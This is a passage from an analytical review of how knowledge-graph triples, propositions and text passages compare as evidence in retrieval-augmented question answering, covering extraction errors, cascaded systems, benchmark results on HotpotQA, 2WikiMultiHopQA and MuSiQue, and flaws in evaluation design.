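Even strong models mishandle hedges. For *GraphMERT*, Belova, Xiao and colleagues (2025) wrote a short passage about chronic kidney disease, which said that brain scans of patients had shown subtle changes in the cerebellum and that the disease "may be associated" with them. They asked four models to complete the triple (chronic kidney disease, has finding site, ?) from the passage. The reference answer, from a standard medical vocabulary, is the kidney. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave that answer, but GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Gemini answered with the grey matter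 of the cerebellum.

The test is somewhat biased toward Gemini's answer, because the passage also places "observable findings at the cerebellar gray matter" and the prompt fixed the relation in advance. But extraction into a graph with a fixed list of relations works in much the same way. If no relation on the list means "may be associated with", a tentative link has to be recorded as a firm one or left out.

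### Events with several participants

The sale of Beta has a seller, a buyer, an object, a price and a date. *HyperRAG* (2026) argues that any straightforward way of splitting such a fact into triples has at least one of three problems: the original facts cannot be recovered, the participants' roles are lost, or the number of events is unclear.

Prizes show how the original facts can become unrecoverable. *Roma* won the Golden Lion in 2018 and *Nomadland* won it in 2020. Splitting these facts around the prize gives four triples:

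- (Golden Lion, awarded to, Roma)
- (Golden Lion, awarded to, Nomadland)
- (Golden Lion, awarded in, 2018)
- (Golden Lion, awarded in, 2020)

All four are true, but they are equally consistent with *Nomadland* winning in 2018. Triples can also lose counts. If Alice, Bob and Charlie write one paper together, an extractor can record that Alice worked with Bob, Bob with Charlie and Alice with Charlie. Three papers, each by a different pair of them, would give the same triples.

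Wang uses co-authors as an example too, but overstates the loss. In *PropRAG*'s version, the triples link each author to the paper, as in (Alice, co-authored, paper), and Wang argues that this loses the fact that the co-authors worked together. But if the graph has a distinct entry for the paper, a program can find all its authors in one step. The information is lost only if "paper" is too vague to identify one paper, or if the search returns only some of the triples.

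### Ways to keep what triples lose

The simplest remedy is to put the extra information into the relation. In Noonan and colleagues' prompt, a sentence about Napoleon yields the relation "commanded a military campaign in 1796 against" and an object that names both the opponents and the war. The prompt also asks for versions of the triple that end in the date or the war, so that a search can find either. The longer triple keeps the facts together, but its relation is so specific that it probably occurs only once in the graph, and a search for it has to rely on similar wording.

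Another remedy is to make the event an entity, like the "2018 Golden Lion" in the running example. Wikidata does something similar with qualifiers, which attach details such as a date to a fact. For the sale of Beta, a program would create "Transaction X" and link it to the seller, the buyer, the price and the date. Wang objects that such structures are artificial and hard to search. This is a bigger problem for a language model, which has to guess which relations to follow, than for a program that knows the structure.

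A hypergraph replaces the arrow between two entities with a hyperedge, which can join any number of them. *HyperRAG* defines a fact with n participants as the set

f = {e₁, e₂, …, eₙ}, with n ≥ 2

so the sale becomes {Acme, Beta, Global Holdings, $500 million, May 10}. The five stay together, but a bare set doesn't show who was the buyer, so a system also needs to store the roles or the original sentence. Extraction is still a source of error. *Optimizing Hypergraph-Based RAG* (2026) uses self-consistency prompting, which usually means running the same request several times and keeping what the outputs agree on.

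PropRAG goes furthest and drops triples altogether. Its unit is the proposition, a short sentence that makes sense by itself, stored with a list of the entities in it. It works as follows:

1. Before any question arrives, the model Llama 3.3 rewrites each passage as propositions, and a program links all the entities that occur in the same one.
2. When a question arrives, a program looks for propositions whose embeddings are similar to the question's.
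3. It extends each one into a chain by adding propositions that share an entity with it, and keeps only the most promising chains at each step. This is known as beam search.
4. The program uses the chains to rank passages, and a language model answers from the top passages.

The ideal result would be the chain P* that best matches the question q:

P* = argmax Score(P, q)

where P ranges over all chains in which neighbouring propositions share an entity. There are far too many chains to check them all, so the program only approximates this. For the Golden Lion question, the chain could be "*Roma* won the Golden Lion at the Venice Film Festival in 2018" followed by "Alfonso Cuarón shot *Roma* on location in Mexico City". The search itself needs no language model, which keeps it cheap.

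Wang reports that PropRAG beats the triple-based HippoRAG2. PropRAG's top five passages contained, on average, 77.3% of the relevant ones on MuSiQue and 97.0% on HotpotQA. However, PropRAG changes both the unit of storage and the search method, so the overall comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from propositions.

Propositions don't completely solve the problem of lost conditions. Wang lists three for the drug trial. One gives the age limit and another the mutation, but the third is only that the drug significantly reduced tumour size in phase 2 trials. If the search returned only the third, the model would be misled just as it would by the triple.

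Propositions are also prose, apart from the list of entities. They keep two benefits of triples, full names instead of pronouns and links through shared entities, but not the three-part form. If they work at least as well as triples, the useful part of a triple is probably its explicit names and links.

### How good extracted triples are

Even when a fact fits into a triple, the extractor can get it wrong. Noonan and colleagues had a language model check triples from 100 HotpotQA examples against their source documents. They compared KBevo's small models with AutoSchemaKG, an existing extraction method:

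| Extractor | Valid | Not supported by the document | Supported but badly formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSchemaKG with Llama 3.1 8B | 35.6% | 11.0% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on worked examples | 96.0% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, after reward training | 84.3% | 6.2% | 9.5% |

The judge looked for five kinds of badly formed triple, which the instructions illustrate:

- an unclear reference, as in (He, founded, the company)
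- a trivial fact, as in (Einstein, is, a person)
- a vague value, as in (Company X, revenue, very high), where the document gives the figure
- a whole clause in one slot, as in (Apple Inc., released the first iPhone which revolutionized the market in, 2007)
- swapped roles, as in (Theory of Relativity, developed, Einstein)

The gap in the table is mostly about form, since the documents supported 89% of AutoSchemaKG's triples. The comparison favours KBevo on form because its training examples came from a prompt that bans pronouns and asks for precise relations, two of the things the judge checks. AutoSchemaKG deliberately treats whole events as entities, so the judge may have marked some of its triples as badly formed.

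Extracting accurate triples is harder from specialist text. Belova and colleagues extracted triples from diabetes research papers and measured their accuracy with FActScore, which estimates the share of facts that have support. Triples from Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, scored 40.2%. Triples from GraphMERT, an 80-million-parameter model they trained on this kind of text and a small expert graph, scored 69.8%. Cleaning the graphs raised the scores to 55.6% and 76.9%, so even the better graph still had many unsupported triples. Belova and colleagues advise against relying on graphs from general-purpose models in medicine or law.

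Models sometimes choose the wrong relation from a fixed list. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) manually checked 50 errors and found that the model confused a region with a country, reversed part and whole, and mixed up the start of an event with a date of birth. It also labelled Salzburg a "notable work" of Mozart, who was born there. A check on form alone would miss most of these errors, because the entities are right and the triples are well formed.

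Results can also change from one run to the next. *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) reports that a model prompted for triples without worked examples is more likely to invent facts and use inconsistent formats, while a model given examples produces too many triples that resemble them and skips valid ones that don't. An extractor that has seen only examples about people and their jobs might overlook where a film was shot, and the person asking would have no sign that the text had included that fact.

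## Triples alone, text alone or both: what the experiments show

Extracted triples drop qualifiers and can be wrong, so most systems that use them also keep the text they came from. Some show the model both, some show it triples and use the text only as a fallback, and some use triples only to find the right text. Experiments on "adding triples" may therefore test quite different things.

### Ways of combining triples with text

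The simplest method puts both triples and text into the prompt, as KS-LLM does with guessed triples and two sentences. Triples extracted from the text can repeat much of it. Chen and colleagues give an example in which 1,000 tokens of triples follow the 3,000 tokens of text they came from, and they argue that this repetition distracts the model.

A cascade starts with the shorter evidence and adds more only if needed. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CIRAG*, first collect triples over several rounds of searching, then proceed as follows:

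1. The model tries to answer from the triples, and replies "Unanswerable" if they aren't enough.
2. After a refusal, it gets the sentences that the triples came from.
3. After another refusal, it gets the full documents, and the program accepts whatever it answers.

*MEGRAG* (Bao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, runs a similar cascade at every hop instead of once at the end. For the Golden Lion question, the triple (2018 Golden Lion, awarded to, Roma) would probably be enough for the first hop, and the model might need a passage only at the second. Chen and colleagues' system reverses the order, answering from text first and turning to triples if that answer looks doubtful.

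Another approach is to choose a source for each search. Guo, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RouteRAG*, train a model to name the source it wants whenever it searches: passages, a graph or both. In the first stage of training, the reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. In the second stage, a correct answer earns

R = 1 + (t_avg − t)/T

where t is the time spent on retrieval, t_avg is the average for the batch and T is a scaling constant. A wrong answer still earns 0 however fast it was, so the model has no reason to skip a search that it needs.

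If the model asks for both sources, the program has two ranked lists of passages to merge. It uses reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each passage d the score

RRF(d) = 1/(k + rank in the passage search) + 1/(k + rank in the graph search)

Suppose that k is 60, a common choice, and that the two searches return these lists for the Golden Lion question:

| Passage | Passage search | Graph search | Fused score |
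|---|---|---|---|
| The 2018 Venice awards | 1st | 2nd | 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.0325 |
| Filming locations of Cuarón's *Roma* | 3rd | 1st | 1/63 + 1/61 = 0.0323 |
| Fellini's *Roma* | 2nd | not found | 1/62 = 0.0161 |
| Biography of Cuarón | not found | 3rd | 1/63 = 0.0159 |

The page on filming locations moves up to second, and Fellini's film drops to third. The formula strongly favours passages that both searches return. With k at 60, a passage that both searches rank 61st scores higher than one that one search ranks first and the other misses.

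Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when the sources are independent. *Hydra* (2025) describes a system that scores evidence from a knowledge graph and from documents partly by whether the sources support each other, and removes low-scoring evidence before it reaches the model. A triple extracted accurately from a passage always agrees with that passage, so their agreement adds no evidence.

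Finally, triples can serve purely as an index. HippoRAG 2 extracts triples from every passage and links them into a graph that also contains the passages. For each question, it finds the matching points in the graph and runs personalised PageRank from them, which simulates a walker who starts at those points, follows links at random and regularly jumps back to the start. The passages the walker visits most often rank highest. A walk that starts from the 2018 Golden Lion can reach the page on filming locations through *Roma*, even if that page never mentions the prize.

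Guo and colleagues use HippoRAG 2 for graph search, so their "graph" option also returns passages, and the model never reads a triple. A gain in such a system is evidence that triples help with searching, but not evidence of how well models read them.

### Early comparisons

Researchers were comparing these forms of evidence before large language models existed. A 2016 study tested the same small neural network with three sources of knowledge on WikiMovies, a set of questions about films. The network answered 93.9% of the questions correctly from a curated graph, 76.2% from Wikipedia articles and 68.3% from triples that a program had extracted from those articles. The questions were built from the curated graph, so it was certain to contain the answers. The other two results are a fairer comparison, and accuracy was about eight points lower with the extracted triples than with the articles.

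UniK-QA, from 2020, turned triples and tables into plain text and searched them together with Wikipedia passages. It beat the graph-based methods of the time by 11 points on questions about a knowledge graph, and improved on the best earlier scores on Natural Questions and WebQuestions by 3.5 and 2.6 points. This suggests that curated triples can add facts that the text lacks, and that a model doesn't need them in triple form.

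### One form of evidence against a mix

Bao et al. and Wei et al. both tested their systems with a single form of evidence, on 1,000 questions from each set. Bao et al. used Qwen3-8B, and Wei et al. used Qwen2.5-7B, an older model of similar size. The table gives the F1 scores.

| What the model reads | 2WikiMultiHopQA, Bao and colleagues | HotpotQA, Bao | MuSiQue, Bao | 2WikiMultiHopQA, Wei and colleagues | HotpotQA, Wei | MuSiQue, Wei |
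|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples only | 61.20 | 68.33 | 43.35 | 64.1 | 59.1 | 37.1 |
| Sentences only | 73.51 | 72.38 | 48.92 | 64.7 | 59.7 | 36.7 |
| Passages only | 74.89 | 73.46 | 43.96 | 61.9 | 61.1 | 34.1 |
| Sentences, then passages | – | – | – | 67.5 | 64.9 | 38.7 |
| Full cascade | 76.34 | 76.95 | 55.15 | 68.1 | 67.0 | 40.9 |
| Full cascade, no extra training | 57.93 | 70.62 | 43.58 | 59.7 | 62.5 | 33.1 |

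The full cascade did best in both studies. Bao and colleagues' version beat the best single form by 1.45 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 3.49 on HotpotQA and 6.23 on MuSiQue.

The two studies disagree on whether triples alone work better than passages alone. Passages beat triples by almost 14 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA in Bao and colleagues' test, but triples beat passages on that set and on MuSiQue in Wei and colleagues' test. The most likely reason is that the systems choose triples differently. Wei and colleagues rank them by similarity to the current query and then have a model discard the irrelevant ones. Bao and colleagues take the first 30 triples, ordered by the rank of their passages. If each passage yielded ten triples, those 30 would come from the top three passages, while the passages-only version could draw on all ten passages. Wei and colleagues' passages-only version also uses the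 whole documents behind the selected triples, so its text isn't filtered as the triples are. The answering model may matter too, as a newer one is probably less distracted by long text.

Wei and colleagues also ran the cascade without triples, using only sentences and passages. Its score fell by 0.6 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 2.1 on HotpotQA and 2.2 on MuSiQue. Using two or more sizes of evidence helped more than using triples in particular. Differences of a point or two on 1,000 questions may also be due to chance.

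Training has the largest effect in the table. Both teams had a much larger model work through 3,000 training questions, then trained the small model to copy its decisions. Without this step, Bao and colleagues' cascade lost 18.4 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 6.3 on HotpotQA and 11.6 on MuSiQue, and scored below the passages-only version on all three. The passages-only version presumably kept the benefit of the training, so the comparison isn't a fair test of mixing triples with text. But it suggests that a small model has to learn how to use the mix.

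Training also affects the comparison with rival systems. Bao and colleagues trained each rival only if its designers had done so. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, their untrained cascade would have ranked below eight of the eleven rivals, including HippoRAG 2. With a stronger model, Qwen3-Max, the cascade led the best rival even without extra training, by 1.9, 3.3 and 5.2 points of F1 on the three sets, although its lead in EM was statistically significant only on MuSiQue.

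### When the model judges that triples are enough

Wei and colleagues' system used triples to answer 76.3% of the questions on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 57.3% on MuSiQue. They conclude that compact triples can resolve most multi-hop questions, but these figures count every question the model didn't refuse to answer, whether or not the answer was correct.

The EM scores limit how many of those answers can have been right. The system got about 59% of all 2WikiMultiHopQA questions right. Even if every correct answer came from triples, the model accepted triples as enough and then answered wrongly on at least 17% of all questions (76.3 − 59). On MuSiQue, where EM was about 29%, the same subtraction gives at least 28% of all questions, or about half of those answered from triples. EM rejects some correct answers, so the true figures may be a little lower.

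Once the model accepts the triples, the program never shows it the text, which might contain a date or condition that the triples lack. Bao and colleagues list a related weakness in their own system, which follows a single path and can't go back after a wrong intermediate answer.

### Text first, triples if in doubt

Chen and colleagues' system starts with text because a model can already answer many questions that way. It works in four stages:

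1. The model reads the documents, reasons step by step and answers.
2. It grades its own answer for correctness, from 0 to 10, and checks whether the answer is clear and informative. An answer that scores below 8 or fails a check counts as doubtful.
3. For doubtful answers, the model extracts triples from the documents, selects the relevant ones and judges whether they are enough, with up to three attempts.
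4. If they are enough, the model answers from the selected triples alone. Otherwise, it gets the triples and the documents together.

Chen and colleagues tested 1,000 questions from each of three sets, with five documents per question, some of them irrelevant. The test involved no search, so it measures only how well the model uses the evidence it is given. The table gives EM for Qwen2.5-7B, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets where they report it.

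| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, step by step | 58.8 | 59.4 | 33.0 |
| Text only, majority of five answers | 59.9 | 62.2 | 34.5 |
| Text and triples together (StructQA) | 60.4 (10,030) | 64.6 (8,909) | 35.0 (9,653) |
| Stages 3 and 4 for every question | 62.6 (13,721) | 68.9 (12,644) | 43.5 (14,769) |
| Full system | 64.2 (5,599) | 69.6 (6,476) | 45.7 (11,268) |

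Putting text and triples in one prompt, as the earlier method StructQA does, added between 1.6 and 5.2 points over text alone. The full system added much more, especially on MuSiQue, and much of that gain came from selecting relevant triples. Without this selection, the scores fell to 59.5, 63.9 and 36.8, about the same as StructQA's. Showing the model a few relevant triples seems to matter more than simply including triples.

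The full system also gives the model a second try at only the questions where its first answer looked weak, which could help even without triples. The majority vote over five text-only answers is a partial control for this, and it gained only 1.1 to 2.8 points. A closer control would have the model select relevant sentences from the documents and try again without triples.

The system turned to triples for 23% of the questions on HotpotQA, 39% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 68% on MuSiQue. For those HotpotQA questions, the triples improved 35% of the answers and made 11% worse, or about 80 and 25 answers out of 1,000 questions. The model's scores for its own answers were only roughly accurate. Answers that it scored 8 were worse than average, yet sending them to the triples stage as well lowered the overall result.

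With GPT-4o mini, a somewhat stronger model, the full system gained 5 to 6 points over text alone on every dataset. With Qwen2.5-7B, it gained 10.2 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 12.7 on MuSiQue. Both models date from 2024.

### Triples as a way to find text

*KiRAG* contains the cleanest test of triples as a search tool. At each step, the program adds the triples chosen so far to the question and searches again. It then ranks documents by their best-scoring triple, and the model reads the top three documents but no triples. *KiRAG* also tests the same procedure with whole documents or sentences in place of triples. The table gives the percentage of the relevant documents that reached the top three.

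| What the program adds to the question | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a single search) | 65.5 | 60.9 | 41.3 |
| Whole documents | 67.8 | 45.9 | 25.9 |
| Sentences from documents | 54.4 | 43.5 | 31.1 |
| The model's own reasoning (IRCoT) | 71.4 | 64.3 | 45.6 |
| Triples | 80.3 | 77.8 | 54.5 |

Adding whole documents or sentences to the query was mostly worse than searching once. A document adds hundreds of words, many of them about something else, whereas the triple (2018 Golden Lion, awarded to, Roma) adds the one name the next search needs. Triples also improved the answers, with an F1 of 30.0 on MuSiQue, against 17.0 for a single search and 24.9 for IRCoT.

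KiRAG uses a trained component to score triples, but the training accounts for little of its advantage. With an untrained component, the three figures for triples were still 76.4, 75.4 and 51.3. The advantage came mainly from later hops. At the first hop, KiRAG was about level with ordinary RAG and occasionally slightly worse, as expected, since there are no triples to add yet.

The text remained important for searching as well as reading. When the program searched a store of triples directly, without fetching documents first, the HotpotQA figure fell from 80.3 to 74.1, but the other two figures hardly changed.

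### Structure in the question and in the documents

*TASR-RAG* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) separates how documents are selected from what the model reads, which most systems change together. The system parses the question into a chain of open triples and extracts triples from the documents it retrieves. It then ranks the documents by how well their triples match the current open triple, and the model reads the best documents.

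The match has two parts:

S = α · S_struct + (1 − α) · S_sem

S_sem compares wording, and S_struct compares types, such as "organisation, company" or "work, software", from a two-level list based on the public vocabulary Schema.org. In the Golden Lion question, the first blank must be a film, so a triple about the neighbourhood Colonia Roma would lose points. Types would not distinguish Cuarón's *Roma* from Fellini's, since both are films.

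Sun and colleagues tested each half separately with Qwen2.5-72B. The table gives EM.

| Version | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 32.8 | 22.7 | 21.6 | 25.7 |
| Triples from the documents only | 44.0 | 34.0 | 40.8 | 39.6 |
| Open triples from the question only | 42.5 | 31.5 | 43.2 | 39.1 |
| Both | 46.2 | 35.6 | 45.1 | 42.3 |

Either half alone gave most of the gain, and adding the other gave only about three more points. Breaking up the question requires no extraction from documents, so someone who wants most of the benefit with the least work might start there.

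The absolute scores are uncertain because the full system's scores here differ from those in the main results, where it scores 38.7 on HotpotQA and 51.8 on 2WikiMultiHopQA with the same model. The scores for ordinary RAG are the same in both. Sun and colleagues don't explain why the full system's scores differ.

Some of the gain over ordinary RAG comes from the form of the answers. With the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, EM on HotpotQA rose from 19.9 to 35.1, but F1 barely changed (41.9 to 42.0). Most likely, ordinary RAG often gave the right words inside a longer reply, and the new system's replies were shorter. On TriviaQA, ordinary RAG had the higher F1, 67.2 against 60.5, although its EM was almost 20 points lower.

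### Triples or propositions in the index

Triples may not be the best index either. *GRASP* (Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu, 2026) indexes a collection by propositions, the short self-contained sentences that PropRAG also uses. It splits a question into single-hop questions and answers each one in a separate run of the model. The program uses the propositions to find passages, which the model then reads.

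They swapped the parts of their system with those of a competing system that combines IRCoT's reasoning with HippoRAG 2's triple graph. They ran the experiment on 1,000 MuSiQue questions, using Gemini 3 Flash.

| Index | Method of reasoning | EM | F1 | Tokens, including building the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositions | GRASP | 50.5 | 65.1 | 15.9 million |
| Triples | GRASP | 49.6 | 63.8 | 29.1 million |
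| Propositions | IRCoT | 40.1 | 54.7 | 19.3 million |
| Triples | IRCoT | 47.8 | 60.4 | 31.5 million |

With GRASP's reasoning, the difference in accuracy between the triple and proposition indexes was within the range of chance, but triples were clearly better with IRCoT's reasoning. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that the sentences IRCoT writes as it reasons make poor queries for propositions.

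A better index may not help much because retrieval is no longer the main source of errors. Jenkins and colleagues inspected 50 wrong answers on MuSiQue and traced 8 to retrieval, 13 to a faulty plan and 23 to the model's misjudgement when it had the right evidence. The other 6 came from errors in the question set, such as an answer key that mixes up two people with the same name.

They also gave the model propositions instead of passages on a random 100 MuSiQue questions. This version had an EM of 50 and used the most tokens of any they tried. They conclude that propositions are good for searching but that the model needs to read whole passages. That agrees with what Gong and colleagues found for triples, but 100 questions are too few to establish it. A version that searched passages directly had an EM of 49, one question fewer.

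### Ordinary RAG against graph-based RAG

Jenkins and colleagues cite two recent studies, including a systematic evaluation of RAG against graph-based RAG, as evidence that extracting triples often makes retrieval worse than in ordinary RAG. Other papers report large gains from HippoRAG 2. The table shows how much the EM results can differ, with ordinary RAG before the arrow and HippoRAG 2 after it.

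| Reported by | Answering model | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 28.9 → 56.8 | 35.2 → 49.7 | 10.2 → 27.4 |
| Bao and colleagues | Qwen3-Max | 40.1 → 64.7 | 53.2 → 58.6 | 18.9 → 41.8 |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 19.7 → 21.5 | 29.5 → 31.2 | 10.3 → 12.2 |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2 → 16.8 | 29.1 → 27.4 | 11.4 → 12.3 |

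On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Bao and colleagues found a gain of 28 points with an 8-billion-parameter model, while Guo and colleagues found a loss of 0.4 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Both used the embedding model NV-Embed-v2, so the difference probably comes from the answering model rather than the retriever. Guo and colleagues also list a score of 60.5 for HippoRAG 2 on the same dataset with GPT-4o mini as the answering model. A small model may fail to connect the passages that the graph finds, or it may give the right answer in the wrong form. With Qwen2.5-7B, F1 was 34.7, about twice the EM, which suggests that at least some of the errors were right answers in the wrong form.

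Results for other graph-based systems are just as uneven. Sun and colleagues tested GraphRAG, which builds a graph and summarises groups of related entities, and the original HippoRAG. With Qwen2.5-72B, the average EM over seven question sets was 29.7 for ordinary RAG, 29.0 for GraphRAG and 39.1 for HippoRAG. With Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary RAG scored 21.1, GraphRAG 17.0 and HippoRAG 18.8. HyperGraphRAG, which joins more than two entities at a time, fell from 31.3 with the large model to 2.2 with the small one. A score that low almost certainly means the system broke down, perhaps because the small model couldn't produce a usable graph, so it isn't a fair test of the idea.

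In almost all of these experiments, the people who ran the comparison had also designed one of the systems. They had much more reason to tune their own system than its rivals. This needn't involve bad faith, and it may explain why each new system beats earlier ones and why the same older system gets such different scores in different papers.

Prompts containing only triples are also much shorter than prompts containing ten passages, so a difference in results could come from length as well as form. None of these experiments compares triples with plain sentences that state the same facts in the same number of tokens, although Canedo held the facts constant when comparing formats.

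### Which questions gain

Questions that need only one fact gain little from triples. On Natural Questions, KiRAG found 72.1% of the relevant documents in its top three, while a single search found 73.1%. Wei and colleagues' cascade had an EM of 46.0 on the same dataset, while MetaRAG, which uses only passages, had 47.8. Bao and colleagues' cascade led its best rival by 0.4 points of F1. On PopQA, Sun and colleagues' system scored 37.7 with the 72-billion-parameter model, while IRCoT, which searches passages repeatedly, scored 52.0.

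Multi-hop questions gain more, though the labelled number of hops can be misleading. Bao and colleagues' system stopped after one search on 89% of HotpotQA questions, even though each question is meant to need two articles. Jenkins and colleagues consider HotpotQA a poor test because models can take shortcuts or already know the answer. Gemini 3 Flash scored 39.5 on it with no evidence at all, but it also scored 39.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so the concern about memory applies to both datasets. MuSiQue, where it scored 17.8, is harder to answer from memory, and Bao and colleagues' full cascade gained most on that dataset.

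On MuSiQue, questions with longer chains needed more text. Bao and colleagues' model used triples, sentences and passages together on 19% of two-hop questions and 53% of four-hop questions. Its F1 still fell from 65.4 to 37.9 as the chains grew longer.

The form of the missing fact, as well as the number of hops, affects whether the model uses triples or text. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, the model relied mostly on triples for questions that compare two things, such as which of two films has the older director. A director's name and date of birth fit easily into triples. It used passages more often for questions that chain relations, where a triple may leave unclear which person or place comes next.

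### What the combinations cost

Combining triples with text can reduce token use if the system stops early. On HotpotQA, Bao and colleagues' system used 72% fewer model calls and 74% fewer tokens than a version that always searched four times, but its F1 was 1.5 points lower. On MuSiQue, it used 58% fewer calls and 60% fewer tokens with no loss in F1. The four-search version does more work than ordinary RAG, though, which makes one search and one call. Each question on 2WikiMultiHopQA still took 11.5 seconds on average, not counting the time to extract triples beforehand. Wei and colleagues' system needs up to three attempts to answer a question that triples can't settle.

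Chen and colleagues' figures show the same trade-off. Using triples only for doubtful answers cut the tokens used per question on HotpotQA by more than half, from 13,721 to 5,599. On MuSiQue, where most first answers were doubtful, it cut them by only about a quarter.

Extraction can use more tokens than any other step. HippoRAG 2 used 17.6 million tokens, or about 1,500 per passage, to index the 11,656 passages in Jenkins and colleagues' MuSiQue test. GRASP's propositions took 5.4 million. Subtracting these from the totals for the two versions with GRASP's reasoning shows that answering 1,000 questions took about 11.5 million tokens with HippoRAG 2's triple graph and 10.5 million with propositions. Nearly all of the difference in total tokens therefore came from building the index.

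The tokens spent on building the triple graph matter less as the number of questions grows. They make up 60% of the total for 1,000 questions on this collection, but at the same rate per question they would make up under 2% for 100,000. A collection that changes every day would need constant re-extraction, so the index that takes fewer tokens to build, or no index, would be the better choice.

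## When the triple that is needed is missing

Most of the experiments so far gave the model evidence that contained the answer. Outside benchmarks, the triple needed to answer a question is often missing, either from the graph or from the part of the graph included in the prompt.

### How a triple goes missing

There are three common causes:

- The graph never held the fact. Perhaps nobody entered the film's locations, or the film is newer than the graph.
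- The extractor skipped it. A passage states the fact, but the extractor took other triples from that passage.
- The search missed it. The graph holds the triple, but the program looked up the wrong entity or cut its list of results too short.

Canedo's test set includes a search failure of this kind. For the question "Where is the poet Alexander Pope buried?", the program picked the wrong person named Alexander and so retrieved triples about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond.

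The right fix depends on why the triple is missing. If it is in the graph but the search did not return it, a better search can find it. If the extractor skipped it, rereading the documents can recover it. If nobody recorded the fact, only a new source can supply it.

An answer that takes more hops is more likely to need a missing triple. If a graph holds a share p of the facts that questions need, and the gaps are independent, all k triples on an answer path are present with probability pᵏ. With p = 0.8, 64% of two-hop paths and 41% of four-hop paths are complete.

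### One missing link

Suppose that a graph contains these triples for the Golden Lion question:

- (2018 Golden Lion, awarded to, Roma)
- (Roma, directed by, Alfonso Cuarón)
- (Roma, country of origin, Mexico)

If a knowledge graph lacks the triple (Roma, filmed in, Mexico City), a program can get from a prize to the film that won it, but not from the film to where it was shot. The program might stop there, or follow the closest relation it can find and answer "Mexico". If a language model fills the gap from memory, it might write Mexico City or Rome.

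A text passage can supply the link missing from the chain. The program turns the missing link into the open triple (Roma, filmed in, ?) and searches text with it. If it finds the sample passage about the film, the model reads that Cuarón shot it in Mexico City and fills the blank. The program also has to check that the passage is about Cuarón's *Roma* and not Fellini's, or it will add a false link to the chain.

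### Canedo's experiments

Canedo's study, which also compared the formats discussed earlier, has the most detailed test of absent triples. It ran 16 experiments with 30,841 trials on six models: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. Of the 125 questions, 82 have one or two hops and come from the LC-QuAD 2.0 question set, and the other 43 have three or more and come from QALD-10. Each question has a formal database query that produces its answer, so a program could pick out the answer path. The program then added true facts about nearby entities until the prompt held 50 triples, of which the path made up 23 on average.

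One experiment kept the answer path and replaced a growing share of the other triples with triples from an unrelated question. For the Golden Lion question, facts about a South Korean university might replace facts about Cuarón and Venice. Replacing all of the other triples changed F1 by +0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.019 to +0.031. The experiment used only four of the six models. Their prior knowledge might have hidden an effect, but the change was still only +0.015 on the 48 questions they couldn't answer unaided.

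In another experiment, Canedo replaced all 50 triples, including the answer path, and tested two prompts. The strict prompt told the model to answer using only the provided facts, and the permissive prompt let it add its own knowledge. The table gives F1.

| Triples in the prompt | Strict prompt | Free to use memory |
|---|---|---|
| The question's own | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Another question's | 0.005 | 0.231 |
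| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

Without the answer path, scores fell sharply under the permissive prompt and even further under the strict one. Almost all the correct answers that remained under the permissive prompt came from the model's memory. When models were given another question's triples, F1 was 0.551 on questions they could already answer unaided and 0.006 on those they couldn't. On a company's private graph, whose facts no model has seen in training, the score would presumably be near the lower figure.

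Unrelated triples also seem to have interfered slightly with memory, since the score was 0.231 with them and 0.299 without any triples. But the 0.299 came from a third prompt, which asked the model to answer to the best of its knowledge, and this wording may explain some of the gap. GPT-5 scored higher with another question's triples (0.387) than with none (0.334), while Haiku 4.5 fell to 0.027.

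The bottom row shows how closely models follow the strict prompt. When the models had no facts to use, F1 was less than an eighth of their score from memory. A second wording of the strict prompt lowered F1 further, to 0.019.

### A false finding about longer questions

Canedo at first concluded that triples help on short questions and hurt on long ones, and then retracted the claim. The table shows how the mistake arose. (The scores for free answers without triples follow from differences that Canedo reports.)

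| Hops | Questions | Own triples, strict prompt | No triples, free to use memory | No triples, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 29 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

When answers with and without triples both used the strict prompt, triples helped at one, two and three hops. At four hops the gain of 0.15 could be chance, because there are only 12 questions and triples did not help on 7 of them. In the original comparison, triples appeared to lower scores by 0.08 at three hops and 0.34 at four, but the prompt also differed, because strict answers with triples were compared with free answers without them.

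This mistake is easy to make because someone who removes the facts from a prompt will naturally also remove the instruction to use them. The baseline then measures how well the model answers when it is free to rely on memory. Canedo suspects that other published evaluations contain the same flaw but hasn't checked.

The retraction covers only the explanation that triples interfere with reasoning over several hops. The scores still stand. On the longer questions, simply asking the model worked better than giving it triples and forbidding it to use anything else. A likely reason is that the prompts often lacked the answer. The triples contained every correct answer for 76 of the 82 LC-QuAD questions but for only 16 of the 43 from QALD. So the study also has unplanned missing triples, most of them in the longest questions.

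It is still unclear whether triples can hurt under the permissive prompt. F1 at four hops was 0.425 with triples and 0.545 without, but the two prompts again differed.

### What the study can't settle

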